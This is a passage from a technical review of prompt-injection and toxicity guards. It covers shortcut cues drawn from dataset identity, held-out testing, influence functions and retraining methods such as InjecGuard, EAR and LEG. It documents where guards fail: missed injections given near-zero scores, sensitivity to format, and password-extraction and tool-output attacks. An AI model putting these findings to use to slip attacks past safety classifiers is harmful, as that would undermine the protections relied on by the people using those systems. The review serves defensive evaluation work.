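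Work on generative models is further ahead. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team built a toxicity detector from sparse features of two Qwen3 models. Using 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts, they computed the share of toxic texts that activated each feature minus the share of clean texts that did. The detector flags a text if it activates any of the few features with the largest differences. In English, the detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed toxic texts and false alarms, exceeded 0.90 without a trained classification layer. The English features worked less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic.

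Each flag can be traced to a feature, a layer and a token position, which isn't possible with most guards. But the selection rule resembles the one Li and Liu used to find trigger words, and it would also pick a feature for the name of a group that appears mainly in toxic comments. The same count could therefore help find cues in a dataset. Sparse features don't necessarily improve detection. On multilingual toxicity with Gemma 2 9B, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports a best F1 score of 0.794 with sparse features and 0.792 with the model's ordinary internal vectors.

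Guards are small enough to try this on. The Qwen Team's autoencoders for these two models have 16 features for every entry in the internal vector. At the same ratio, an autoencoder for DeBERTa-v3-base would have 12,288 features per layer. These features would be harder to interpret than those in a causal model because attention runs in both directions. A researcher would also have to switch features off and check, separately for harmless texts and attacks, that the injection score changed.

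## Evidence from the training data

A guard learns its cues from its training data, so an auditor who has the data can look for them there. The auditor can find trigger words by comparing word counts between attacks and harmless text, as Li and Liu did. But some cues, such as an email header or a fixed opening line, identify the dataset a text came from. These can predict the label almost perfectly even though they have nothing to do with attacks.

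### How a dataset's identity gives away the label

Developers often build a training set from many public datasets, some of which contain only attacks or only harmless text. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts to study the effect on classifiers. For most tests, Fomin merged two very similar datasets, leaving 17. Six of these contain only attacks, five only harmless text and six both.

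If $d$ stands for the dataset that a text $x$ came from, the probability that $x$ is an attack is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\,P(\text{attack} \mid x, d).$$

When every dataset has a single label, the last factor is always 0 or 1. A classifier that can identify which dataset a text came from can then determine its label, whatever the text's author intended. For a mixed dataset such as deepset's, in which 37 per cent of the texts are attacks, the source alone isn't enough to determine the label.

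Mosscap, an extreme case, contains about 10,000 attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password. In Fomin's version, every text includes the same instructions to the chatbot, which contain the password "LIGHTHOUSE", so a classifier could detect all of these attacks from that one word.

### Holding out one dataset at a time

Developers usually shuffle all their texts together, train on most of them and test on the rest. The test texts come from the same datasets as the training texts, so a cue such as "LIGHTHOUSE" works equally well on both. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher trains a classifier on every dataset except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

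Fomin's classifiers are linear probes on text-generating models, not encoder guards. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B processes a text, and a logistic regression computes a score from the model's internal vector at the end of the user's message. Only the logistic regression learns from the labelled texts.

Fomin measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probe's AUC was 0.996 with shuffled data and 0.912 with whole datasets held out, so it ranked 4 in 1,000 pairs wrongly on familiar datasets and 88 in 1,000 on unfamiliar ones. Across four models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

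The table compares the Llama probe's accuracy on new texts from datasets used in its training with its accuracy on datasets left out of its training. The two columns use different samples of texts.

| Dataset | Attacks (%) | Accuracy, dataset familiar (%) | Accuracy, dataset held out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Mosscap | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Qualifire | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 |
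| Enron | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Deepset | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| SafeGuard | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 |

When trained without Enron, a dataset of ordinary business emails, the probe flagged about one in six of those emails. This is probably because most of the remaining emails in the training data came from LLMail and BIPIA, which consist almost entirely of attacks, so the probe learned to associate email format with attacks.

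The largest fall was on Jayavibhav, which is half attacks and half harmless text, so datasets with a single label can't fully explain the problem. Some of the fall is also unrelated to shortcuts. Holding out a dataset can remove most examples of one kind of attack from the training data, and a classifier may then miss those attacks because it never learned about them. When Fomin held out both datasets of harmful requests at once, the probe's accuracy on them was 45 per cent, compared with 71 per cent when it could train on one of them.

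How the AUC was calculated may also add to the gap. It ranks texts from all the datasets together, but a different probe scored each dataset, and the probes' scores may not be comparable. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. But accuracy within individual datasets also fell, so differences in scale can't explain the whole gap.

### Features that depend on particular datasets

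To see how recognizable the datasets are, Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset each text came from, using Llama's sparse features. It was right 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 5.6 per cent for guessing. However, an attack detector might not use this information.

Fomin tested that more directly by training an attack detector on the sparse features and checking how its weights changed when a dataset was missing. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

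$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Here is an example with invented weights, using two features and three datasets:

| Feature | All data | Without Mosscap | Without Enron | Without Deepset | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.90 |
| Fixed opening instructions | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 0.10 |

The role-play feature keeps at least 90 per cent of its weight when any one dataset is left out of the training data. The weight on opening instructions falls by 90 per cent without Mosscap, so their value as a cue depends on that dataset.

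Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28 per cent) were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 (44 per cent) were on Gemma-3-27B. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 would lower the share to 14 per cent, and a cut-off of 0.7 would raise it to 56 per cent.

Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were at least 1.5 times as likely to be active on attacks as on harmless text, so they would have passed as signs of an attack in a simple frequency comparison. One of the six kept only 3 per cent of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out.

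But a feature with low retention can still be relevant to attacks. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password attacks, so a feature that detects requests for passwords would also lose weight without it. Six of the 14 shortcuts depended on Mosscap, and retention can't distinguish those that detect the fixed instructions from those that detect the attempt to get the password. Weight can also shift between two features that carry similar information when the data change, which would lower the retention of one even if the detector still used the same information.

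Removing all 14 features barely changed the detector's performance on held-out datasets, where average AUC went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features compensating, and doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the fall in AUC. Removing the 16 directions in Llama's ordinary vectors that best distinguished the datasets had a larger effect. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, but it rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the responses of software tools. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore also seems to help detect attacks.

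### Reweighted explanations

In a linear classifier, a feature with value $z_j$ adds exactly $z_j w_j$ to the logit, so these products are a natural explanation of a verdict. Fomin proposes multiplying them by retention:

$$\text{influence}_j = z_j\, w_j\, r_j.$$

Suppose a text has a value of 1.0 for the role-play feature and 1.2 for the fixed instructions. Their ordinary contributions are 4.0 and 6.0, so the instructions rank first. After reweighting, the contributions are 3.6 and 0.6, so role-play ranks first.

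Reweighting changed the top 20 features for 98 per cent of the 1,000 texts that Fomin checked. The features that dropped out had an average retention of 0.265, compared with 0.990 for those that replaced them. But the formula guarantees that the replacements will have higher average retention. Nobody has tested whether the new lists help people.

The reweighted explanation is also less faithful, because the classifier used the weight $w_j$. If the fixed instructions were the main reason for a flag, an explanation that gives them less weight misdescribes the verdict. An auditor looking for shortcuts may learn more by comparing the two lists and investigating the features that fall furthest after reweighting.

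Even the ordinary contributions need careful interpretation. Fomin lists the ten largest for a role-play prompt that the probe flagged with a probability of 0.896. They add up to about 60, but that probability corresponds to a logit of only 2.15, so the remaining terms must add up to about −58. The third-largest contribution came from a feature labelled as non-English or encoded text, although the prompt was in plain English.

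### What carries over to encoder guards

Fomin included encoder guards only for comparison. The table shows what percentage of each kind of text the detectors flagged. Prompt Guard 2, Protect AI v2 and Deepset v2 ran with their normal settings. The Llama probe appears twice, once with its default threshold of 0.5 and once with a threshold set to give the same false-alarm rate as Prompt Guard 2. The probe was never trained on the dataset it was scoring.

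| Classifier | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Protect AI v2 | 0 | 73.6 | 8.0 | 100 | 4.2 |
| Deepset v2 | 99.8 | 96.6 | over 99.9 | 100 | 82.4 |
| Llama probe, matched threshold | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 11.5 | 0.4 |
| Llama probe, default threshold | 69.7 | 71.2 | 66.7 | 79.2 | 6.8 |

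At the matched threshold, Prompt Guard 2 detected more jailbreaks, indirect injections and password-extraction attacks than the probe. This contradicts Fomin's summary, which reports that the probe did better on indirect injections. Protect AI's model detected none of the harmful requests, but a request can be harmful without being an injection. The perfect scores on password extraction may come from the instructions that all those texts share. Testing this would require harmless texts with the same instructions.

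These figures don't show whether the encoder guards rely on dataset identity. Fomin didn't retrain the guards with datasets held out, and Meta and Protect AI don't disclose enough to tell which of the datasets their guards were trained on. But training a guard, like training a probe, favors any cue that predicts the label, and fine-tuning adjusts the whole encoder, which gives it more freedom to learn such cues. The effect could be larger or smaller than in Fomin's probes.

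The retention score doesn't transfer directly to fine-tuned encoders. Fomin's features stay the same in every training run because the underlying model is frozen. Fine-tuning an encoder changes what each entry in its final vector represents, so comparing the weight of entry 300 in two versions of a guard would be meaningless. An auditor could instead compare the effect of replacing "ignore" in the same sentences across versions that were each trained without one of the datasets. The auditor would need to train each version with several random seeds, because Shire and Kim found large differences between seeds.

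The best evidence from an encoder guard comes from PIGuard's public training data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports that these data contain 1,116 texts from BIPIA, a benchmark that hides injections in emails, tables and answers about code. With the threshold set for 1 per cent false alarms on each benchmark, PIGuard detected 95.1 per cent of BIPIA's injections, even though the test used attack strings that were not in the training data. It detected 2.1 per cent of the injections in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents.

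PIGuard had apparently learned what BIPIA injections look like in their usual surroundings. A further comparison, using InjecAgent, supports this. PIGuard's training data contain 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. When the instructions appeared inside product records, PIGuard detected 52.1 per cent of the texts with familiar instructions and 55.8 per cent of those with unfamiliar ones. The test could have missed a modest benefit from familiarity, because only nine instructions were unfamiliar. Li and Liu published their data and code, so someone could measure the effect of the BIPIA texts directly by retraining PIGuard without them.

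Horizon-Labs, a newer guard, detected 82.2 per cent of AgentDojo's injections. A search of the five training datasets that contain injections in documents and tool responses found none of AgentDojo's attack templates. The search covered only exact copies, so it could have missed paraphrases. Still, training on texts in a similar format may matter more than training on the same attacks.

Other studies of encoders also suggest that the source of a text matters. Shire and Kim found that false alarms by their DeBERTa and DistilBERT classifiers depended mostly on whether harmless text was structured like an injection, but the text's source had a smaller, separate effect. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) trains RoBERTa and DeBERTa classifiers on three datasets and tests them on others. One of its test sets takes its attacks from one dataset and its harmless texts from NotInject,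 so the source reveals the label in the test as well. A classifier could score high on this test set because it happens to separate the two sources, or low because it reacts to trigger words.

Shallow networks can have this problem too. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector built from them scored well on data similar to its training data but had an F1 score of 0.46 on deepset's dataset, which it was not trained on.

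The training data for toxicity filters often comes from social networks. According to work reviewed in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (Shahi and Majchrzak, 2025), a model trained on one platform may not work on another. For instance, if most of a filter's toxic examples came from Gab and most of its harmless ones from Wikipedia, it could learn to recognize the conventions of each site. Holding out whole platforms from training would test for this.

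### Tracing a verdict to training examples

Word attributions can't highlight a cue such as "this looks like a BIPIA email", but the training texts that influenced a classification might reveal it. An auditor could measure one text's influence by removing it, retraining the guard and seeing how the score changes. Doing this for every text would take 546 training runs for deepset's guard. Influence functions estimate the change in score without retraining.

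Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied the method to BERT. For a verdict on text $x$, the influence of training text $x_i$ is

$$I(x_i) = \nabla_\theta L(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x_i).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $L(x)$ is the loss for the verdict the network gave, $L(x_i)$ is the loss for the training text with its own label, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Suppose the network had a single weight, with gradients of −2 for the verdict and −3 for a training text, and $H = 6$. The influence would be $(-2)(-3)/6 = 1$. A positive value means removing the training text should make the network less confident in its verdict.

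The mathematics guarantees this only for simpler models whose training loss has a single minimum. Han and colleagues therefore checked it in BERT by removing a tenth of the training texts and retraining the model with five random seeds. They tested film reviews and inference, where BERT decides whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the average change in confidence, in percentage points.

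| Training texts removed | Film reviews | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive of the verdict | −6.00 | −11.62 |
| Most opposed to the verdict | +0.17 | +2.01 |
| Random | −1.67 | +0.13 |

The method clearly found texts that supported a verdict. The evidence that it found opposing texts is weaker, especially for film reviews, where removing those texts hardly changed BERT's confidence.

Han and colleagues also used influence to look for a known shortcut in inference, the number of words that the two sentences share. On sentence pairs designed to expose this shortcut, the most influential training pairs, both supporting and opposing, tended to share many words. They measured this pattern by fitting a curve and found it about five times as strong on the specially designed pairs as on ordinary ones. They warn that finding a cue in influential texts is necessary but not sufficient to show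 that a model used it.

An auditor could do the same with a guard by checking whether the most influential texts come from one dataset. If BIPIA's code examples contributed most to the flag on the programmer's question about a warning, the question's format would be a more likely cause than the word "ignore". Han and colleagues didn't test safety classifiers, and they trained only the last four of BERT's twelve layers to save computation. Scoring 10,000 training texts for one verdict took about ten minutes on a single graphics card. At that rate, Li and Liu's 76,755 texts would take about 77 minutes per verdict.

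### When the training data are closed

An auditor without the training data can't compute influence or hold out a dataset, but can still compare a finished guard's scores across sources. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three guards, Protect AI v2 and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. He set each guard's threshold to give about 1 per cent false alarms on deepset's harmless texts, then used that threshold on several datasets. The guards missed from 1 to 97 per cent of attacks, depending on the guard and the dataset.

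The guards gave the attacks they missed an average attack probability of 0.01 or less, so an application would have treated them as clearly safe. A very low threshold would guarantee this result, because every missed attack must score below the threshold. The comparison doesn't show why the guards missed these attacks. The attacks could have had unfamiliar formats, or they could have been kinds that the developer never meant the guard to detect.

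Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, describe the checks they run on each release of their detector. One is leave-one-dataset-out testing, which only a developer can do, but two others need only scores and labelled test texts. The first measures the correlation between a text's length and its score, and they treat anything beyond 0.3 in either direction as a warning. Outsiders would do better to calculate this separately for harmless texts, since attacks may be longer. The second finds the threshold each dataset would need to give the same false-alarm rate. If these thresholds differ widely, the same score means different things depending on where a text came from.

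An auditor can then test a suspected format by putting the same harmless message into an email, a table and a tool output. If only the tool output gets flagged, the format triggered the flag. It's best to write the messages after the guard's release so that they can't be in its training data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reasons from dates in a similar way about a Llama model that it tests as a detector. The model's training data end six months before AgentDojo's release, so it can't have memorized AgentDojo's attacks.

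## Retraining a guard to drop a cue, and guards built to explain themselves

If a guard flags the programmer's question because it contains "ignore", training the guard on harmless sentences with that word should correct the error. Retraining can therefore test the diagnosis as well as repair the guard. But a guard that had become more permissive overall would also accept the question, so the retrained guard should still detect attacks and should improve more on harmless text containing the suspected cue than on other harmless text.

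### InjecGuard before and after retraining

Li and Liu trained a guard in the usual way and then ran it on each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token can't be an attack, so if the guard flagged a token, they treated that token as biased. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless texts around random combinations of these tokens, and a language model checked them for harmful content. Li and Liu then added the texts to the training data and retrained the guard from scratch. Their list of training data includes 762 such texts (about 1 per cent of the total), presumably those that passed the check.

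To cover formats such as emails and CSV files, Li and Liu had earlier added 435 attacks that GPT-4o-mini wrote in 17 formats, but this made over-defence worse. The table shows the percentage of texts each version classified correctly. The versions in the last four rows all include the extra attacks.

| Training | NotInject | Ordinary harmless text | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 75.22 | 78.53 | 70.17 |
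| Basic data, retrained with new harmless texts | 89.38 | 84.73 | 71.57 |
| Extra attacks added | 64.31 | 81.36 | 75.95 |
| Standard shortcut remedy | 86.73 | not reported | 65.53 |
| New harmless texts, training continued | 68.14 | 82.11 | 74.81 |
| New harmless texts, retrained from scratch (InjecGuard) | 87.32 | 85.74 | 77.39 |

(The figure of 74.81 follows from the average that Li and Liu report for that version.)

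Retraining from scratch cut the false alarms on NotInject from 121 of 339 sentences to 43, while attack detection rose slightly. Accuracy on ordinary harmless text rose by only 4 points. On a set of harmless texts that are hard to classify but weren't chosen for their trigger words, it rose from 87.86 to 91.15 per cent. The improvement was largest on NotInject, as expected from the diagnosis.

The experiment lacks a control, though. The new texts share NotInject's style, so the guard may simply have learned to accept that style. Li and Liu could have tested this by retraining with texts built around random tokens that the guard hadn't flagged. They argue that a wrongly identified word such as "book" would do no harm beyond reducing the improvement, but they don't measure by how much.

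The standard remedy, a regularization method by Wang and colleagues, discourages a classifier from relying on suspected shortcuts. It made only two more errors than InjecGuard on NotInject, but it lowered attack detection by 10 points. This may be because trigger words are useful evidence in real attacks, so a guard that ignores them will miss some attacks.

The number of new texts also matters. With 500, the guard accepted 74.63 per cent of NotInject and detected 80.55 per cent of attacks. With 2,000, it accepted 92.63 per cent and detected 71.12 per cent, so some of the gain may come from the guard becoming more likely to label any text "benign". Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on the same benchmarks, which probably inflates the final scores a little. They also report only one figure per version, and Shire and Kim's results suggest that another random seed could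 change such figures noticeably.

Continuing to train the finished guard on the new texts helped much less than retraining it from scratch. The guard may have relied too heavily on the biased tokens for a little more training to correct this. Anyone trying to repair a published guard without its original training data can't retrain it from scratch, so they are left with the less effective method.

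The 30.8 per cent improvement over the best existing model claimed in InjecGuard's abstract is a relative gain. Average accuracy over NotInject, ordinary text and attacks was 83.48 per cent for InjecGuard and 63.81 per cent for Protect AI v2, a difference of 19.7 percentage points. The comparison leaves out Lakera Guard, a commercial product, which averaged 77.23 per cent.

The scan misses words that a guard flags only in combination. Scanning DeBERTa-v3-base's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens takes about half an hour at the 15 milliseconds per text that Li and Liu measured, but testing all 8 billion pairs would take about four years. The scan also misses formats such as tool outputs, which aren't in the vocabulary, and InjecGuard still raised many false alarms on those after retraining.

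### Penalising reliance on group names

Another way to remove a cue is to penalise the classifier during training whenever an explanation shows that the cue mattered. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT and the names of social groups in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. They trained classifiers on posts from Gab and sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They listed 25 group names that had high weights in a simpler classifier based on word counts in the Gab data. In explanations of BERT's verdicts, several of these names, including "muslim" and "jews", ranked among the 20 most important words.

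The explanations came from Sampling-and-Occlusion (SOC). If $s(x)$ is the logit for hate minus the logit for non-hate, the importance of a word $w$ is

$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x) - s(x_{\setminus w})\big],$$

where the average runs over different wordings of the nearby text. Kennedy and colleagues added the squared importance of every listed name in a text to the ordinary loss $L'$:

$$L = L' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2.$$

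Here $S$ is the list of names, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A name that raises or lowers the logit difference by 3 adds $9\alpha$ to the loss.

To measure false alarms, they used 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing the names and assumed that none was hateful. BERT flagged 22 per cent of them. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick later repeated the experiment with the original code in *Reproducibility Report* (2021). The table shows both sets of results for models trained on Gab. F1 measures hate-speech detection on Gab posts, and the articles columns give the percentage of news articles not flagged.

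| Classifier | F1, original | Articles, original | F1, repeat | Articles, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.91 | 77.79 | 60.14 | 70.48 |
| Group names deleted from all texts | 63.44 | 89.78 | 57.84 | 84.35 |
| Penalty on simple deletion scores | 64.14 | 89.43 | 56.45 | 90.23 |
| Penalty on SOC scores, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 69.52 | 83.16 | 64.24 | 74.56 |
| Penalty on SOC scores, $\alpha = 1$ | 66.67 | 90.06 | not reported | not reported |

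In the original experiment, the stronger SOC penalty reduced false alarms about as much as deleting the names, but gave an F1 score 3 points higher. This suggests that group names help a classifier detect hate when it also uses the words around them. The weaker penalty's gain of 1.6 points in F1 is less convincing, because BERT's score had a standard deviation of 3.1 over ten training runs.

Purohit and colleagues got lower scores on Gab but found the same pattern, with the weaker penalty improving both measures by about 4 points. They did not find that pattern on Stormfront. Kennedy and colleagues had reported that the stronger penalty raised the share of articles accepted from 92.29 to 95.40 per cent, but Purohit and colleagues found a fall from 91.87 to 90.86. BERT trained on Stormfront raised few false alarms even without the penalty, so there was less to correct.

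Retraining also changed the explanations. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of important words, but this is weak evidence of success because the penalty directly lowers that score, and the news articles are a better test. "Blamed" and "poisoned" rose in the ranking, and Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the classifier had learned more from the context of group names. But "stayed" also rose, by 5,606 places, and entered the top 20, which looks more like a new shortcut than a sign of hate.

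### Spreading attention without a word list

This kind of penalty only covers the words on its list. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of leaving "woman" and "women" off the list when training a classifier on misogynous tweets. They used template sentences to measure how often the classifier ranked a hateful sentence above a harmless one that mentioned the same group. It did so 78.11 per cent of the time with the full list and 68.58 per cent with the shortened one, which was below the 70.97 per cent for BERT without any penalty.

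Their alternative, entropy-based attention regularization (EAR), penalises attention that concentrates on a few tokens, whichever tokens they are. It averages the attention weights over all heads in a layer and applies a second softmax to get $a_{ij}$, the weight from token $i$ to token $j$. The entropy at token $i$ is

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij},$$

which is highest when the weights are equal. If $H^{\ell}$ is the average entropy over the tokens in layer $\ell$, the training loss is

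$$L = L_C - \alpha \sum_{\ell} H^{\ell},$$

where $L_C$ is the ordinary classification loss. The second softmax flattens the weights considerably. In a text of twelve tokens, attention that goes entirely to one token still has 97 per cent of the maximum entropy, so the penalty works with small differences.

The table compares EAR with ordinary BERT and with Kennedy and colleagues' penalty. Ranking is the template measure, where chance is 50 per cent, and F1 measures how well the model detects hate in real tweets. For Italian, Attanasio and colleagues machine-translated the list of names.

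| Dataset | Ranking, BERT | Ranking, name penalty | Ranking, EAR | F1, BERT | F1, name penalty | F1, EAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English misogyny | 70.97 | 78.11 | 80.08 | 70.21 | 60.47 | 70.83 |
| Italian misogyny | 47.30 | 45.54 | 48.59 | 83.56 | 81.73 | 84.68 |
| Hate against various groups | 69.38 | 56.15 | 74.31 | 70.14 | 86.24 | 91.88 |

EAR improved the ranking on English misogyny without lowering F1. In Italian, all three classifiers ranked the template sentences slightly worse than chance, so EAR didn't solve the problem there. The high F1 score on the third dataset means little, because 88 per cent of the test tweets are hateful and a classifier that flagged everything would score about 94.

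These results don't establish that concentrated attention caused the errors, since attention weights don't measure contributions to the verdict. EAR may work partly by reducing BERT's overfitting, which would help regardless of the cue. It would be useful to compare EAR with another general penalty, such as one on large model weights, tuned to give the same F1 score.

Attanasio and colleagues also used entropy to search for cues in ordinary BERT classifiers. They averaged each word's entropy over the training texts and listed the words with the lowest values. Most were slurs or sexual terms, but "girls", "trying" and "okay" also appeared. They suggest starting with these lists when looking for problems. Unlike Li and Liu's scan, this method examines words in real sentences, but it still produces a list of single words.

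### What Meta changed in Prompt Guard 2

Meta changed the labels, training data, loss and tokenizer together when it developed Prompt Guard 2. According to *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta's paper on the software that includes the guard, the company narrowed the labels because Prompt Guard 1 was meant to detect any text that might divert a model from its task. This caused too many false alarms when the guard had no information about the user's intent or the application's purpose. An email containing "send me the report" could be a normal request in one application and an injection in another. Adding harmless texts to the training data can't fully correct these errors, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

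The new loss includes the energy penalty on harmless training texts. For logits $z_k$, the energy of a text is

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The energy is about −6.0 with logits of 6 for benign and −6 for malicious, and about −2.0 with logits of 2 and −2. Both pairs of logits classify the text as benign, but a penalty on strongly negative energies favours the second. Meta says the penalty stops the guard from fitting the harmless training texts too closely.

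Meta tested both guards on a private English benchmark built from datasets it hadn't used for training. With thresholds that allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless texts, Prompt Guard 1 detected 21.2 per cent of attacks and the larger Prompt Guard 2 detected 97.5 per cent. The AUC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998. So Prompt Guard 1 already ranked most texts correctly, but a few harmless ones scored as high as typical attacks, which pushed the 1 per cent threshold above the scores of most attacks.

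Meta credits the new loss with the increase in detection but gives no results for a version with only that change, so the labels or the data could have contributed as much. Prompt Guard 2 still reacts to trigger words, as the removal test on NotInject showed.

### A guard that labels its own words

The methods described so far try to stop a guard from relying on the wrong words. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, by Islam and Surdeanu, describes LEG, a guard that marks the words behind its verdict as it classifies a text. LEG screens for requests for harmful content, such as help with fraud or violence, rather than for prompt injections specifically. It uses a DeBERTa-v3 encoder, which comes in three sizes, with two small classification layers, or heads, on top.

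The encoder produces a final vector $h_i$ for each of $n$ tokens. For the verdict, LEG combines these into one vector $v$, using a learned weight $\alpha_i$ for each token:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{w^{\top}h_i + b}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{w^{\top}h_j + b}}, \qquad v = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i h_i, \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{prompt}} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_p v + b_p).$$

The second head labels each token safe or unsafe from that token's vector:

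$$\hat{y}_{\text{token},i} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_t h_i + b_t).$$

Existing datasets label whole prompts, so Islam and Surdeanu used GPT-4o-mini to create word labels. They asked it to explain why a prompt was safe and, separately, why the same prompt was unsafe, listing the relevant words each time. One of the two questions always had a false premise. If GPT-4o-mini gave the correct verdict both times, they kept the words that appeared in both lists. Otherwise they trained only the verdict head on that prompt. This produced word labels for 66 to 86 per cent of the prompts, depending on the dataset. A human expert who labelled 50 prompts from each test set agreed with GPT-4o-mini only moderately, with Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) between 0.44 and 0.55.

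The training loss combines a verdict loss $L_{pc}$ and a word-label loss $L_{ec}$:

$$L = \frac{L_{pc}}{2\sigma_1^2} + \frac{L_{ec}}{2\sigma_2^2} + \log\sigma_1 + \log\sigma_2.$$

The network learns $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, which balance the two tasks. Each task uses cross-entropy but gives extra weight to some errors. For a token with label probability $p_t$, the cross-entropy is multiplied by

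$$1 + \delta_t(1-p_t)^{\gamma}, \qquad \delta_t = \frac{|c_{\text{safe}} - c_{\text{unsafe}}|}{c_{\text{safe}} + c_{\text{unsafe}} + \epsilon},$$

where the $c$ values count the token's safe and unsafe uses in the training data, $\gamma$ controls how fast the extra weight shrinks as the guard becomes confident, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The extra weight applies only if the token's label matches its more common use. Suppose "kill" is unsafe in 90 training texts and safe in 10, so that $\delta_t$ is about 0.8. Missing it in a threat can then cost up to 1.8 times the normal loss, while wrongly marking it in "How to kill a computer process?" costs the normal amount.

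This weighting could strengthen the association between "kill" and danger, the kind of shortcut that causes over-defence. Islam and Surdeanu found that the full loss beat plain cross-entropy in 22 of 36 comparisons. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in eight, so the benefit is uncertain.

The next table gives F1 scores for the largest version (304 million parameters), trained and tested on the same dataset. The verdict-only guard has the same encoder but no word labels. The SHAP column shows how well SHAP explanations of that guard match GPT-4o-mini's labels.

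| Dataset | Verdict, verdict-only guard | Verdict, LEG | Word labels, SHAP | Word labels, LEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.37 | 87.54 | 45.94 | 79.60 |
| WildGuardMix | 87.08 | 87.74 | 39.88 | 75.83 |
| ToxicChat | 74.51 | 78.58 | 21.47 | 65.99 |

Learning to label words didn't make this version's verdicts less accurate. A smaller version, built on DeBERTa-v3-base, lost 8 points on ToxicChat, but changing the threshold recovered most of the loss. LEG produces both the verdict and the word labels in one pass, whereas each LIME explanation in the study took 1,500 passes.

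LEG's large lead over SHAP on word labels comes mostly from its training on GPT-4o-mini's labels. SHAP is meant to show which words affected the classifier, so if the verdict-only guard relied on a word that GPT-4o-mini had labeled irrelevant, SHAP would lose points for correctly identifying it. LEG's labels were also less reliable on new data. After training on ToxicChat, it scored 38.07 on WildGuardMix, while a network trained only to label words scored 47.89.

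Training with word labels may reduce false alarms. The largest version of LEG trained on WildGuardMix wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of harmless XSTest prompts that contain words such as "kill", compared with 6.4 per cent for the verdict-only guard. The effect wasn't consistent across model sizes and training sets, and the training data mattered more. LEG on DeBERTa-v3-base flagged 40.0 per cent of these prompts after training on AEGIS2.0, but 5.6 per cent after training on WildGuardMix.

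### Are LEG's word labels faithful?

LEG's design doesn't guarantee that its word labels explain its verdicts. The verdict doesn't depend on $W_t$, the weights of the word-label head, so replacing them with random numbers after training could change the word labels without changing any verdict. The two heads share an encoder, which may encourage them to use similar information, but the word-label head learns to reproduce GPT-4o-mini's choice of words, regardless of what the verdict head relies on.

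Context mixing also makes the labels harder to interpret. The vector at "kill" contains information about "computer" and "process", which helps the second head recognise a harmless use. But information from another word in the prompt could also lead the head to mark "kill", so a label's position may not show which word caused it.

Islam and Surdeanu tested faithfulness by masking the words that LEG marked as unsafe with the most confidence, then measuring the verdict's F1 score again. Because they masked the input words, the test avoids the problem of mixed vectors. These are the results for the largest version, trained and tested on the same dataset:

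| Dataset | Full text | One word masked | Two masked | Three masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.75 | 66.11 | 50.31 | 37.80 |
| WildGuardMix | 87.97 | 83.91 | 80.15 | 77.68 |
| ToxicChat | 79.76 | 70.94 | 63.23 | 56.84 |

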